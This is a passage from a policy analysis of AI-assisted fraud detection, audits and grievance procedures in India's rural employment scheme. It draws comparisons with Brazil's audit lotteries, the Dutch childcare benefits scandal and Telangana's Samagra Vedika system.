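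About 49% of the suspicious money was therefore rejected, but this does not measure precision, the share of flagged claims that were actually fraudulent. A few large claims could account for most of the rejected money, and a hospital can lose a claim over missing paperwork without having committed fraud. The two sets of figures may also cover different claims. If they covered the same ones, the average flagged claim would be worth about ₹5,900, well below the roughly ₹15,800 that the average hospital stay cost the scheme in 2024–25. The authority also reported 2,283 desk audits and about 120 joint field audits, but one audit can cover many claims, so these numbers do not show how many flags anyone investigated.

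In Madhya Pradesh, the urban development department used AI to analyse towns' purchases through two online portals. *AI helps Madhya Pradesh govt identify 135 chief municipal officials for graft* (Singh, 2026) reports that the department has held 392 officials and staff responsible for irregularities, including 135 chief municipal officials. By April 2026 it had acted against 146 officials, dismissed seven, recovered about ₹4 crore and begun action against more than 80 contractors and suppliers.

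These are real consequences, which many audits of the jobs scheme have not been shown to produce. But the figures come from the department's own senior official, and precision can't be calculated without the number of flags. Software may also be better suited to checking purchases than attendance. Many towns buy the same goods, so a high price stands out, and each purchase leaves a record with a seller outside the office. The result is therefore most relevant to materials fraud in the jobs scheme.

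The Comptroller and Auditor General, K. Sanjay Murthy, told a conference of state finance secretaries that audits using AI and machine learning had exposed numerous fraudulent cases in state benefit schemes. The claim is credible, since auditors have long found fraud by comparing databases. But Vajiram & Ravi's summary of the speech does not give the number of flags or confirmed cases, so it is hard to judge how often the software is wrong.

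India is not unusual in lacking such figures. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of 24 US federal agencies, a third did not regularly monitor or evaluate their anti-fraud work, and half did not regularly make changes in response to evaluations. The jobs ministry could do better with little extra work, because officials already have to verify flagged attendance before wages go out and would only need to record what they found.

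## Internal audits, government audits and village social audits

The ministry's main AI project for auditors is the Rural Internal Audit Portal, which Chouhan launched on 28 June 2026. It covers the ministry's rural programmes in general, including the jobs scheme, but serves only internal audits, one of the three kinds of audit that can uncover fraud in the scheme.

| Audit | Who carries it out | What they can check | What follows a finding |
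|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The ministry's accounts office | Whether offices spent money properly and followed the rules | The office reports what it has done, and the finding is settled or stays open |
| Audit of accounts | State auditors or chartered accountants, and the Comptroller and Auditor General | Accounts and spending; the Comptroller can also examine results and computer systems | A report goes to the government and then to Parliament |
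| Social audit | The Gram Sabha, with help from a state Social Audit Unit | The records, the finished work and what workers remember | A public hearing, then discipline, prosecution or recovery of the money |

### The Rural Internal Audit Portal

According to IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled rural internal audit portal to strengthen transparency* (2026), the ministry began piloting the portal in Chandauli district, Uttar Pradesh, in April 2025, well before its launch, and the main modules were working by October. Mangalorean's *Rural development ministry launches real time audit portal to replace manual tracking* apparently describes the same system. It lists four features, none of which needs AI: a live dashboard, a way to escalate delays, different access for different officials, and better coordination.

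The portal handles an audit from planning to closure. If auditors find that a district office bought cement without a tender, for example, they record an observation. The office answers with an action taken report, which might say that it has disciplined the officer responsible. If the answer is good enough, the observation is settled and archived. The ministry previously had no central store of these records, so it was hard to tell whether an office kept making the same mistake.

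Some internal audits only check compliance, meaning whether an office followed the rules. In "risk-based" audits, auditors spend more time where problems are more likely or would do more damage. An internal audit manual from the Controller General of Accounts, an office in the finance ministry, suggests auditing high-risk areas at least once a year and low-risk ones perhaps once every two or three years.

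Suppose a ministry has 120 offices to audit and enough staff for 60 audits a year. If it rates 30 offices as high-risk, it can audit those every year and the other 90 once every three years, for a total of 60 audits a year. If new software rated 45 offices as high-risk, the same plan would require 70 audits a year, and the ministry would have to choose ten to drop.

Auditors can do all this without AI. According to the manual, they usually look at discretionary decisions, large payments, offices with poor past audits and spending in March, when departments rush to use up their budgets. The manual also recommends ordinary data software that can test every transaction instead of a sample.

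The ministry describes most of the audit portal's AI as a future addition. The Sentinel's *Government launches AI-enabled Rural Internal Audit Portal to strengthen financial oversight* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the portal is designed to integrate AI and machine learning for "risk assessment, audit prioritisation and decision support". The portal already has a map that helps auditors find places nobody has audited, according to the National Informatics Centre's *Ministry of Rural Development Launches AI-Enabled Rural Internal Audit Portal* (2026). The map may be more useful at first than a risk score, because a score based on past audits would have little data for those places.

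Other civil ministries may soon use the portal too, as the Controller General's office has approved it in principle for their accounts offices. A mistake in how it scores risk could then affect much more than rural programmes.

Internal auditors mostly read what other officials wrote, so if the paperwork for a fake crew is in order, an auditor in the district office has little to object to. The manual treats evidence from outside sources, and evidence that auditors collect themselves, as more reliable. For the jobs scheme, the best outside source is usually the person listed on the muster roll.

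### Audits of the accounts

The Ministry of Rural Development's draft rules of 7 August 2026, *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026 related to VB G RAM G Act*, cover audits of the scheme's accounts and social audits. Each year, the state's Director of Local Fund Audit, an equivalent authority or a chartered accountant would audit the accounts in every district. The state would send the certified accounts and the audit report to the Comptroller and Auditor General and to the central government, which must put the report before both houses of Parliament.

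An accounts audit can find money that is unaccounted for in the books, as in Jharkhand, where the scheme's online data didn't match the certified accounts. It is less likely to detect that a labourer who worked 25 days is listed for 40 on the muster roll, because the payments match the records.

The Comptroller can also audit the scheme at any time and decide what to examine, including its information technology. That could make this the most useful audit for finding out whether the fraud software works. An IT audit could test how often the attendance app rejects real workers, or check a sample of flags that officials dismissed. The ministry has not published figures on either, and the Comptroller is better placed than most outsiders to get them.

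The Comptroller's office also announced a shift to remote and hybrid audits, to widen their coverage and reduce the time auditors spend in the offices under audit (CAG 2025, a press release). Remote audits suit the jobs scheme's payment data fairly well, but someone still has to visit the site to check physical works such as ponds.

### The draft audit rules

The ministry gave the public 30 days to object to the draft rules, so it could have finalised them from early September. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

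Section 20 of the Act requires the Gram Sabha to conduct "regular social audits" of all works and the village council to hand over its records, including digital records and location-tagged photographs. Section 24(e) calls for a stronger social audit and lets the ministry prescribe other technology. Section 26 lets the central government make rules for auditing the accounts, in consultation with the Comptroller and Auditor General.

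The Act's preamble names audits as one use of AI, and Section 24(e) would be an obvious place to give AI a formal role in them. The draft relies on this clause but does not mention AI. It requires only a "designated digital portal", which would store and publish findings and pass late cases to a more senior official. No rule requires that social auditors receive the flags raised by the ministry's fraud software. The draft also does not specify whether this portal would connect to the Rural Internal Audit Portal. Unless the ministry links the two, an internal auditor could visit a district office without knowing what villagers had found there.

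Every village council would have a social audit at least once every six months. With roughly 250,000 councils, that means about 500,000 audits a year, far more than many states have managed.

A state's Social Audit Unit, which trains the auditors and organises the hearings, must be independent of the offices that run the works. The head of the national auditor's office in the state would chair the unit's governing body. The state's top rural development official would be a member but could not chair it, and five members would come from civil society organisations or academic and training institutions. The people who run each village's audit must come from outside the village council's area, and at least a quarter of the village auditors must belong to Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe households, groups that have long faced discrimination.

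The central government would decide how each unit selects its director and how long the director serves. It would also pay for the audits from the scheme's administrative budget. In May, the Ministry of Rural Development published another draft covering that budget, *Seeking objection/suggestion on draft for VB G RAM G Administrative Expenses Rules* (2026). With central funding, a state government could not punish its auditors by cutting their budget, but a late transfer from Delhi could stop audits in many states at once.

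The draft lets social audits cost up to 1% of the scheme's total expenditure, within the 9% limit on all administrative spending, but sets no minimum. If the scheme spends the expected ₹1.51 lakh crore, 1% is about ₹1,510 crore, or ₹30,000 for each of the 500,000 audits. If it spends only ₹86,000 crore, as much as MGNREGA's recent annual budgets, the maximum falls to about ₹17,000 per audit.

Even the lower figure might be enough for a modest audit. Four auditors for five days at ₹500 a day each would cost ₹10,000, leaving ₹7,000 for travel, training, public hearings and the unit's offices. But a state could spend a tenth of that and still be within the limit.

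### One pond in a social audit

Suppose the village that had to choose between a pond and a road chose the pond. Its muster rolls show that 60 people each worked 50 days on the pond, which was meant to be 3 metres deep. Software flagged the attendance because some photographs looked reused, but an official cleared the flag and released the wages. Somebody also told the Social Audit Unit about it, though the draft rules don't require this.

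The Programme Officer, who runs the scheme in the block, must give the unit the muster rolls, measurement book, bills, sanctions and complaints register at least 15 days before the hearing. The public must get access to the same records at the same time, in a searchable, downloadable form.

The auditors go from door to door with the muster rolls. They find 54 of the 60 people listed, who remember working about 40 days each, not the 50 recorded. By their account, the rolls list 540 days too many, worth ₹1.62 lakh. People can misremember work they did months ago, so the auditors also measure the pond. It is only 2.4 metres deep, so the crew dug 4,800 cubic metres, not 6,000. At two cubic metres per person per day, this took 2,400 days of work, or 40 for each of the 60 people.

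The finding is much stronger because the two checks agree. Silt could have made the pond shallower, but it would not have changed what the workers remembered. The auditors also compare the bills with the cash book and bank statements to see whether anyone charged for materials that never arrived.

They then present their findings to a special meeting of the Gram Sabha. Council members and the staff who ran the work must attend and answer questions, and any villager can speak. The head of the district administration, or an official sent in their place, attends as an observer. The observer may keep the meeting orderly, but a labourer may be less willing to accuse an official in front of another.

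Guidelines from November require district ombudspersons, who handle complaints about the scheme, to attend at least three social audit hearings a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Ombudspersons must attend at least 3 gram sabhas a month* (2026). In a district with 300 village councils, each audited twice a year, the minimum would cover 36 of the 600 hearings held annually.

After the meeting, the draft sets a deadline for each step:

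| Latest date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Day 7 | The Social Audit Unit uploads its findings and the minutes |
| Day 14 | Council members, staff and the observer finish pointing out errors |
| Day 21 | The Programme Officer receives the final findings |
| Day 51 | The Programme Officer reports what action they have taken |
| Day 81 | If they missed that deadline, the district head reports instead |
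| Day 111 | A public hearing in the block reviews the report |
| Day 126 | The Social Audit Unit decides whether to close the case |
| Five months | The state has recovered all the missing money |
| Seven months | The whole process is complete |

The draft gives the observer, council members and staff seven days to ask for corrections, but it does not give workers the same chance. If the auditors recorded a worker's testimony wrongly, she would have to raise it some other way, while the official she accused could ask for changes.

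The Programme Officer's role is a bigger weakness. The Act makes this official responsible for sanctioning village works, monitoring them and ensuring that workers get paid, so a finding about the pond may also be a finding about the Programme Officer. The portal moves a case to the district head only if no report arrives on time. A poor report that arrives on day 50 stops the automatic escalation, leaving the people at the block hearing and the Social Audit Unit to reject it.

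If the state recovers the ₹1.62 lakh, ₹97,200 goes to the central government and ₹64,800 to the state, in line with the 60:40 split. That is fair for invented workdays, because the stolen money is the taxpayer's. But if an official had taken a cut of wages for real work, the money would belong to the workers, and the draft's instructions on recovery don't mention repaying them. The draft's general duty to take "corrective action" might cover repayment, but the final rules would be clearer if they included it explicitly.

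The official could also lose their job or face prosecution. The Act's own penalty is a fine of up to ₹10,000, which is small compared with ₹1.62 lakh. Serious deterrence would therefore have to come from criminal law, dismissal or getting the money back, and states have so far recovered only about an eighth of what social auditors found missing.

### Evidence from Andhra Pradesh, Indonesia and Brazil

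Andhra Pradesh took up social audits earlier and more seriously than other states. *Spectators or Participants* (Aiyar and Kapoor Mehta, 2019) describes six rounds of audits there since 2006, covering more than 21,000 village councils. It calls Andhra Pradesh the only state that had taken steps to make social audits a permanent institution, although MGNREGA required them everywhere.

In *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, Afridi and Iversen used official reports to follow the effects of repeated audits in the state. Employment rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The amount lost in each labour-related irregularity fell modestly, while the number of irregularities involving materials rose. The audits seemed good at finding irregularities, and villagers seemed to get better at using the audits, but repeated audits did not deter officials from further wrongdoing.

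The difference between wages and materials makes sense, since workers notice missing wages much more readily than inflated cement bills. Officials may have moved from one kind of theft to the other as the audits improved, though auditors may also have become better at spotting bad bills. The two explanations are hard to separate because the data come from audit reports.

Weak consequences may explain why the audits didn't deter more theft. Even in 2024–25, Andhra Pradesh recovered less than 2% of the money its auditors found missing that year. Officials who expect to keep the money even if they are caught have little reason to stop. Development Pathways' *Social Accountability in the Delivery of Social Protection* (2018), a case study of the same audits, also considers local inequality, politics and how the bureaucracy works as possible explanations. Better audit software would not change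 these.

In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, the economist Benjamin Olken told randomly chosen villages in advance that government auditors would definitely check their project. Olken then compared the reported spending with engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost. Less money went missing in those villages than in the others. Encouraging more villagers to attend project meetings did much less on average and seemed to reduce the theft of wages but not of materials, much as in Andhra Pradesh.

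These results support dividing the jobs scheme's audit work. Social auditors are well placed to check attendance and wages because they can ask the workers, while engineers and accountants are better placed to check cement. Software that compares prices across districts could help the engineers and accountants choose which bills to examine.

Brazil offers evidence on whether software can choose where auditors go. From July 2006 to March 2013, the country held 40 lotteries to pick municipalities for audits. According to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, the lotteries led to 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, covering more than 22 billion reais of federal money. The reports went to the federal police, the federal audit court and the municipal legislatures, among others, which made them hard for a mayor to suppress.

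*A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (Ash, Galletta and Giommoni, 2025) describes a model trained to predict corruption from municipal budgets. The model builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the mistakes of those before it. In simulations, auditing the municipalities that the model rated riskiest detected almost twice as many corrupt ones as the same number of random audits.

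This was a simulation, so mayors had no chance to adapt to the model. Once municipalities knew that auditors were using it, some would probably learn to make their budgets look normal. The method also dates from at least 2021, when Ash, Galletta and Giommoni described it in a working paper, *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*. Newer models might predict better, but they would still need reliable audit results to learn from. Brazil had unusually good results for this purpose because it chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. Most Indian states have no comparable results.

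### Why some audits should stay random

Targeting could nearly double the discoveries from the same number of audits, but targeting every audit would weaken deterrence in low-risk villages. Suppose an audit office can visit 100 of 1,000 village councils in a year, and software rates 200 of them as high-risk. If every audit goes to those 200, each has a 50% chance of a visit and the other 800 have none. An official in a low-risk village who worked this out could steal without worrying about the auditors.

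If the office keeps 20 audits for councils that it picks at random from the 800, each of the 800 has a 2.5% chance of an audit. If 40% of the high-risk councils and 15% of the others have serious fraud, the office would find, on average, eight fewer cases among the high-risk councils and three more among the others. In return for a net loss of five cases, it gets information about the 800 councils that it would otherwise know nothing about.

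Three cases in 20 visits suggest that about 120 of the 800 councils have serious fraud, but with so few visits the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 300. If ten similar offices pooled 200 random audits and found fraud in 30, the plausible range for the fraud rate would be about 10% to 21%, which is narrow enough to show whether the software was missing a lot of fraud.

The Controller General's manual explains that when every record has an equal chance of selection, auditors can apply their results to the records they didn't choose and calculate how confident to be. They can't easily apply the results this way if they choose records using experience and judgement. The same limit applies when software chooses records based on its predictions, however good those predictions are.

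In principle, every village council gets a social audit every six months, so nobody has to choose which villages to audit. But many states have never come close to that, and the draft rules don't say how a state that is short of auditors should choose which villages to skip. A public lottery would be the safest way, because it would give every council some chance of an audit and stop officials from quietly leaving out their friends.

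The draft requires state, district and block staff of the Social Audit Unit to re-inspect a random sample of "social audit cases", with the percentage to be set later. However, it defines a case as an irregularity, complaint or shortcoming that a social audit has already identified. A village where the auditors took a bribe and reported nothing would have no cases, so this check would never select it. The unit must also conduct test audits to verify the quality of its work. It could cover such villages by doing some of these test audits in randomly chosen villages with clean reports.

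### Whether the Act strengthened social audits

LibTech India, the consortium that counted the deleted workers, argued in December 2025 that the Act has "no new provisions" against corruption. In a statement published by Siasat, it said MGNREGA already provided for social audits and public hearings, but governments "routinely under-funded and weakened" them. On this view, officials failed to carry out the old law, and a new law with more biometrics would not fix that.

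The government takes nearly the opposite view. In the Bill's Statement of Objects and Reasons, Chouhan wrote that the social audit mechanism "shall be strengthened". The government also points out that the Act lets the centre investigate complaints, suspend funds where it finds serious irregularities and order remedies.

The text of the Act favours LibTech India's case. Section 24(e) calls for stronger social audits but leaves the means to later rules, and section 20 sets no minimum number of audits and no budget. The power to suspend funds isn't new in practice either, since the centre stopped West Bengal's money in 2022 under the old law. Suspending funds keeps officials from stealing them, but workers who did nothing wrong also lose their jobs.

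The draft rules of August 2026 strengthen the government's argument by adding specific deadlines, automatic escalation and limits on who can run the Social Audit Units. They also partly address another of LibTech India's concerns, that the public would lose access to detailed records, by requiring the Programme Officer to publish muster rolls and other audit records online in machine-readable form. LibTech India noted that India's data protection law still allows access to information that another law requires to be public, so a clear rule on publication would help anyone requesting the records.

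Deadlines won't help much if there are too few auditors to meet them, and funding was the main weakness LibTech India identified. The ministry could settle much of this part of the dispute by publishing, for each state, how much it released for social audits and how many villages had both audits that year.

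## Who makes the final decision, and how workers can contest it

In July, the government promised to leave the "final call" to people, but according to Hindustan Times, that promise concerned projects. Officials also make other decisions, some of which matter more to a worker than the choice of project. For example, an official has to decide within days whether to pay a flagged wage, while a social audit reaches the village months after the work.

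| Decision | Who makes it | What software can do | Does the July promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a work | The Gram Sabha approves the plan, and an authorised official sanctions the work | Block it, if the digital portal does not accept the entry | Yes |
| Accepting a day's attendance | An authorised person at the site, using a biometric system | Block it, if the worker's face does not match | No |
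| Cancelling a job card | The Act does not name anyone | Shut out a worker whose card is still valid | No |
| Holding a wage | Officials who verify flagged entries | Hold it until somebody verifies the entry | No |
| Recovering stolen money | State officials, under the state's revenue laws | Start an inquiry | No |
| Stopping a state's funds | The central government, under section 29 | Supply evidence | No |

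Even for projects, the promise covers less than it seems, because the Act requires officials to take up every sanctioned work through a designated portal. If the portal rejects the entry for a pond because its location is missing, the village has to add the location before it can dig. This ordinary form-checking involves no AI, but it can stop a project just as effectively.

An official can cancel a job card only if it is a duplicate, the whole household has moved away for good, or all its adults have died. Failing to complete e-KYC is not a ground for cancellation, but a worker who hasn't completed it may be unable to record attendance, which would make her card useless. Cards also expire after three years, and officials may renew them "after due verification". A household could therefore lose its card without anyone having to show that one of the three grounds applies.

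Section 29 lets the central government stop a state's funds after a complaint, if it is satisfied that there appears to be a case. An official could easily base a complaint on a large number of software flags, though a flag is not itself a complaint. The section does not require a hearing for the workers who would go unpaid.

The software has more power over wages than over anything else, because under the procedure announced with the October app, payment waits until an official has verified the flagged entries. An official who is busy, absent or nervous can therefore leave a worker unpaid without deciding that she did anything wrong.

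### What a reviewer needs

For a person's decision to be more than a formality, the reviewer needs enough time, the reason for the flag, a way to find out what happened, and the power to overrule the software.

Time is the easiest of these to estimate. India has roughly 7,000 blocks, so the 2.28 billion person-days of 2025–26 come to about 1,100 attendance entries per block per day, assuming 300 working days. If software flagged 6.5% of them, the rate in the invented example used earlier to calculate precision, one block official would receive about 70 flags a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take nearly 12 hours.

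If the official has two hours a day to review 70 new flags, he can clear 12 and leave 58. After 20 working days, 1,160 flags are waiting, and a worker flagged that day will wait 97 more working days if the official reviews them in order. He could instead clear all 70 each day by spending less than two minutes on each, which is enough time to look at two photographs but not to telephone anyone.

Sorting the flags by work site would shorten the queue. The ministry could also set a deadline after which the wage is paid unless an official has recorded a reason to hold it. The government would then pay some fraudulent wages and struggle to recover them, but workers would no longer bear the whole burden of the backlog.

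The official needs to know the reason for a flag because different reasons call for different checks. If he sees only "suspicious attendance", he doesn't know whether to compare photographs, look at a map or ask about a shared bank account. He also needs facts from outside the app, because a supervisor or another member of the crew might quickly settle a question that a second look at the photograph could not.

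Officials have the formal power to overrule a flag, but using it is risky. An auditor may later ask whether an official who cleared a fraudulent entry was part of the fraud, while holding an honest entry will probably bring a complaint from a labourer. Section 32 of the Act protects officials from legal proceedings over anything they do in good faith. This should reassure an official who honestly clears a flag, but it equally protects one who honestly trusts a wrong flag, and it may not protect either from a transfer or an angry superior.

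### Do people overrule software?

Experiments suggest that people, even experts, often follow bad advice from software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 scans. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

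The experiment was small, and a scan is harder to interpret than a photograph of a labourer at work. But the radiologists had years of training and were looking directly at the evidence, and a block official checking attendance may have neither advantage.

People may accept more of an AI system's errors when correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a labelling task with AI suggestions and randomly varied how much they had to do when they found an error. People who had to correct errors, rather than just mark them, engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. If clearing a flag in the jobs scheme requires a written explanation and a new photograph, while leaving it in place requires nothing, officials will probably leave too many in place.

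Not every experiment finds that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received advice that conflicted with other warning signs. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert in the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or in the two that followed. People may defer to any advice that looks official, in which case officials could still accept a wrong flag against a worker.

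In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, shortly before the experiment, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

Overruling software can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The others did better, apparently because they used information the algorithm lacked and used it well. In the jobs scheme, the information that software lacks is at the work site, so an official who overrules flags from a desk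 may do no better than most of the judges. A corrupt official could also overrule flags to protect friends.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

During the 2000s and 2010s, the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents receiving childcare allowances as fraudsters. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, which for some was tens of thousands of euros, and families lost homes and jobs.

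From 2013 the Dutch tax office used a risk model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. A civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but received no information about why they scored highly.

The human review was fairly direct, since the reviewer could look at the parent's file, but the reviewer could not tell whether the score reflected a missing receipt or a foreign passport. That makes it hard to conclude that the model was wrong, so a reviewer can easily keep looking until they find a problem.

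The rules punished small mistakes severely. If a family paid €10,000 for childcare, received €8,000 in allowance and could not prove that it had paid the last €200 of its own share, the tax office could reclaim the full €8,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law for years, so even parents who appealed to it usually lost until it changed its position in October 2019.

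Investigators in the scandal also targeted whole groups without using the model. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office over its treatment of 232 families who used one childminding agency. Officials suspected the agency, stopped the families' allowances before establishing what each family had done, and then took far too long to deal with their objections. The jobs scheme could repeat this mistake without sophisticated AI if one suspicious photograph holds up the wages of everyone on a site.

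The government eventually accepted most of the criticism. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised €30,000 to each affected family. After long resisting the term, it acknowledged institutional racism at the tax office in May 2022.

### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

Telangana, a state in southern India, offers a closer comparison with the jobs scheme. Since about 2016 it has used Samagra Vedika, a system that combines government databases into a profile of each resident. The databases share no common ID number, so the software uses names, addresses and other details to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. Officials use the profiles to check who qualifies for benefits such as subsidised food.

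Tapasya, Kumar Sambhav and Divij Joshi investigated the results for Al Jazeera in *How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024). They describe Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw. In 2021, while he was ill with cancer, the system listed him as a car owner, which made the family ineligible for subsidised food. The software had apparently confused him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

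Bee went from office to office during the pandemic to explain that her family had no car. The officials she met were the human review, but they believed the database and expected her to prove that the family didn't own one, which is hard to do. Visiting her home or checking the full name on the car's registration would probably have settled the matter in her favour.

The state cancelled more than 18.6 lakh food cards between 2014 and 2019 without giving the households notice, and rejected about 1.42 lakh new applications. Some of these cancellations came before Samagra Vedika, so the software can't have caused them all. The government replied that the people it had removed were not entitled to the food, and that removing them had saved a lot of money.

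In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the roughly 19 lakh cancelled cards in the field. By July, 491,899 households had applied, and officials had processed 205,734 of the applications. They found 15,471 of those households (7.5%) eligible.

Officials upheld more than nine in ten of the decisions they re-examined, but they worked for the same state government that had cancelled the cards, and households that had moved, died out or given up would not have applied. If the 7.5% error rate held for the remaining applications, about 37,000 households would have wrongly lost their food cards. It took a Supreme Court case to find the first 15,471, because officials had cancelled the cards before visiting anyone.

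Both governments let a person look at the case, but neither gave that person a good reason to doubt the software, and both stopped the benefit before the family could answer. The jobs scheme's October procedure also stops the money first, but it requires somebody to verify the entry. The ministry has not published how long verification may take or whether the official has to speak to the worker.

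### One withheld wage

Suppose a woman works six days on the village pond and earns ₹1,800. The app flags her attendance for one day because the photograph looks like an earlier one, and her wage stops.

Technical staff should measure the work within three days of the muster roll closing, and the worker should be paid within 15. After the sixteenth day, the state owes her compensation of 0.05% of the unpaid wage per day, or about 18% a year. On ₹1,800, that comes to 90 paise a day, or ₹27 for a month's delay.

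The state pays the compensation first and then recovers it from whoever caused the delay. To find out who did, it must divide the payment process into stages, each with a time limit and a responsible official. The Act's examples of stages include measuring the work, computerising the muster roll and generating the wage list, but not checking a flag. The examples are not a complete list, so a state can add flag checks. It should do so, because otherwise each office could truthfully claim to have finished its own stage on time even when a flag check delayed the payment.

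Section 25 covers complaints about unpaid and late wages, so a worker can use it whether or not software caused the delay. The final complaint rules came out on 2 November. Business Standard's *Govt notifies grievance rules under VB-G RAM G Act, sets 15-day deadline* (2026) describes three levels of complaint officers, in the village council, block and district. Workers can complain in person, by speed post, online or through a helpline. Nobody can refuse to register a complaint because of its language, format or a procedural mistake.

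If a worker complains in person, staff must enter her complaint on the digital platform by the next working day. She then gets a receipt with a registration number, on paper if she complained offline, according to IANS's *Govt notifies grievance redressal rules for rural employment scheme* (2026). This protects workers without smartphones, because a complaint with no number is easy to lose.

The officer has seven working days to finish the enquiry and 15 days to resolve the complaint. But Section 23 of the Act gives the Programme Officer only seven days to dispose of a complaint, and Schedule I treats failure to do so within seven working days as a breach punishable by the Act's fine. A worker can reasonably expect an answer in about a week, but the complaint automatically moves up to the next level only after 15 days.

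If she gets an answer she disagrees with, she can appeal within 45 days, and each appeal should take no more than 30 days. The table shows the timetable if she complains to the village council on the first day her wage is late, appeals every decision on the day it arrives, and every office takes the full time allowed.

| Days after the muster roll closes | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | Technical staff have measured the work |
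| 15 | She has been paid |
| 16 | She complains to the village council |
| About 25 | The council's officer has finished the enquiry |
| 31 | The officer has resolved the complaint |
| 61 | The Programme Officer has decided her first appeal |
| 91 | The District Programme Coordinator has decided her second |
| 121 | The state authority has decided her third |

If she wins only at the end, she gets her ₹1,800 four months after finishing the work, plus ₹94.50 in compensation. If she takes the full 45 days before each appeal, the process lasts more than eight months. Few people would spend that long pursuing six days' pay, so for most workers the outcome depends on the first complaint.

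The rules for that first complaint are better than the known rules for checking a flag. The Act requires an enquiry "through spot verification or inspection", so someone should visit the site. The officer can call for records and electronic data, which ought to include both photographs and the reason for the flag. But the final rules guarantee her a hearing only "wherever necessary", and an officer who has never spoken to her is poorly placed to decide that she was not at the pond. Schedule II of the Act goes further and gives every worker an opportunity to be heard at all levels.

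As in a social audit, the people who hear the case may also have caused the problem. The village council probably ran the site, and the Programme Officer, who decides the first appeal, may have left the flag unchecked. The Ministry of Rural Development's draft complaint rules of May 2026 set out the same order of appeals, and the final rules follow the Act on this point. The District Programme Coordinator is the first person in that order who is clearly outside the village and the block, but also has to run the scheme.

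### The ombudsperson

Workers can also go outside this chain and complain to the district ombudsperson. Guidelines that the ministry announced on 18 November allow ombudspersons to take complaints about wages, late-payment compensation, muster rolls and job cards, according to IANS's *Centre issues new Ombudsperson guidelines to strengthen accountability under VB-G RAM G* (2026). Those subjects cover nearly every way a flag could hurt a worker. The ombudsperson can hold an enquiry and issue an award, and a digital platform tracks what officials do about it.

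The guidelines also encourage field visits, with time-stamped and location-tagged photos. In the case of the woman at the pond, the ombudsperson could compare the two suspicious photos, visit the site and ask the rest of the crew whether she was there, which is close to the independent check that Bismillah Bee needed.

Much depends on who gets the job. The New Indian Express' *Grievances under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that the ministry has widened the pool to people with experience in rural development, public administration, law, academic work, social work or management. A retired block official would know where wages get stuck, but might also be inclined to trust former colleagues. The state government makes the appointment and also pays the compensation for late wages.

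The guidelines also create appellate authorities. The ministry's announcement gave no time limit for an award or an appeal, so the ombudsperson might be quicker than the ordinary chain or much slower. The Act also does not specify how an award would release a wage that the payment system is holding. It lets an ombudsperson establish that somebody has broken the law, which can lead to a fine, but the fine does not get the worker the ₹1,800 wage.

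She could also go to a High Court, which can review unlawful government action under the Constitution. Telangana shows that courts can force a state to check its records, but that this can take a long time. A case over one week's wage would cost far more than the wage.

### Must anyone tell her about the flag?

The Act does not require anyone to tell a worker that software has flagged her attendance. To her, a payment delayed by a flag looks the same as one delayed by a shortage of funds or a slow bank, both of which are common. She may wait weeks for money that she could have released by showing her face to an official.

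If a worker complains, the officer must give her the conclusions of the enquiry in writing, but "Payment delayed because of an attendance discrepancy" would probably satisfy that requirement without mentioning software. Schedule I is more useful to her because it opens the scheme's accounts and records to the public and lets any person obtain copies within three working days. The software's flag and the official's response to it are arguably records of the scheme, so she could ask for them if she knew there was a flag.

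India's data protection law is unlikely to help workers much in contesting decisions. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate when they are likely to use it for a decision about someone, which would cover attendance records. But it lets the state process data for benefits without asking for fresh consent, and its rights to see and correct data apply mainly to data people have consented to share. It gives no right to an explanation of an automated decision. Under rules the government notified in November 2025, most of the Act's obligations do not start until May 2027.

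The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the information technology ministry released the same month, are more relevant here. They call for human oversight and for explanations that the people using a system can understand, and they encourage organisations to provide ways to complain. However, they are voluntary, so a worker could quote them in a complaint but not use them to demand her wage.

The rural development ministry could solve most of this with a text message and a notice at the village council office. Both would need to give the date of the flagged entry, the reason in plain words, the official responsible for checking it and the deadline for a decision. The council already has to hold a weekly public meeting on works, payments and complaints, where staff could help people who can't read the notice. Staff would have to be careful about reading out names, because neighbours might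 mistake a flag for a finding of fraud.

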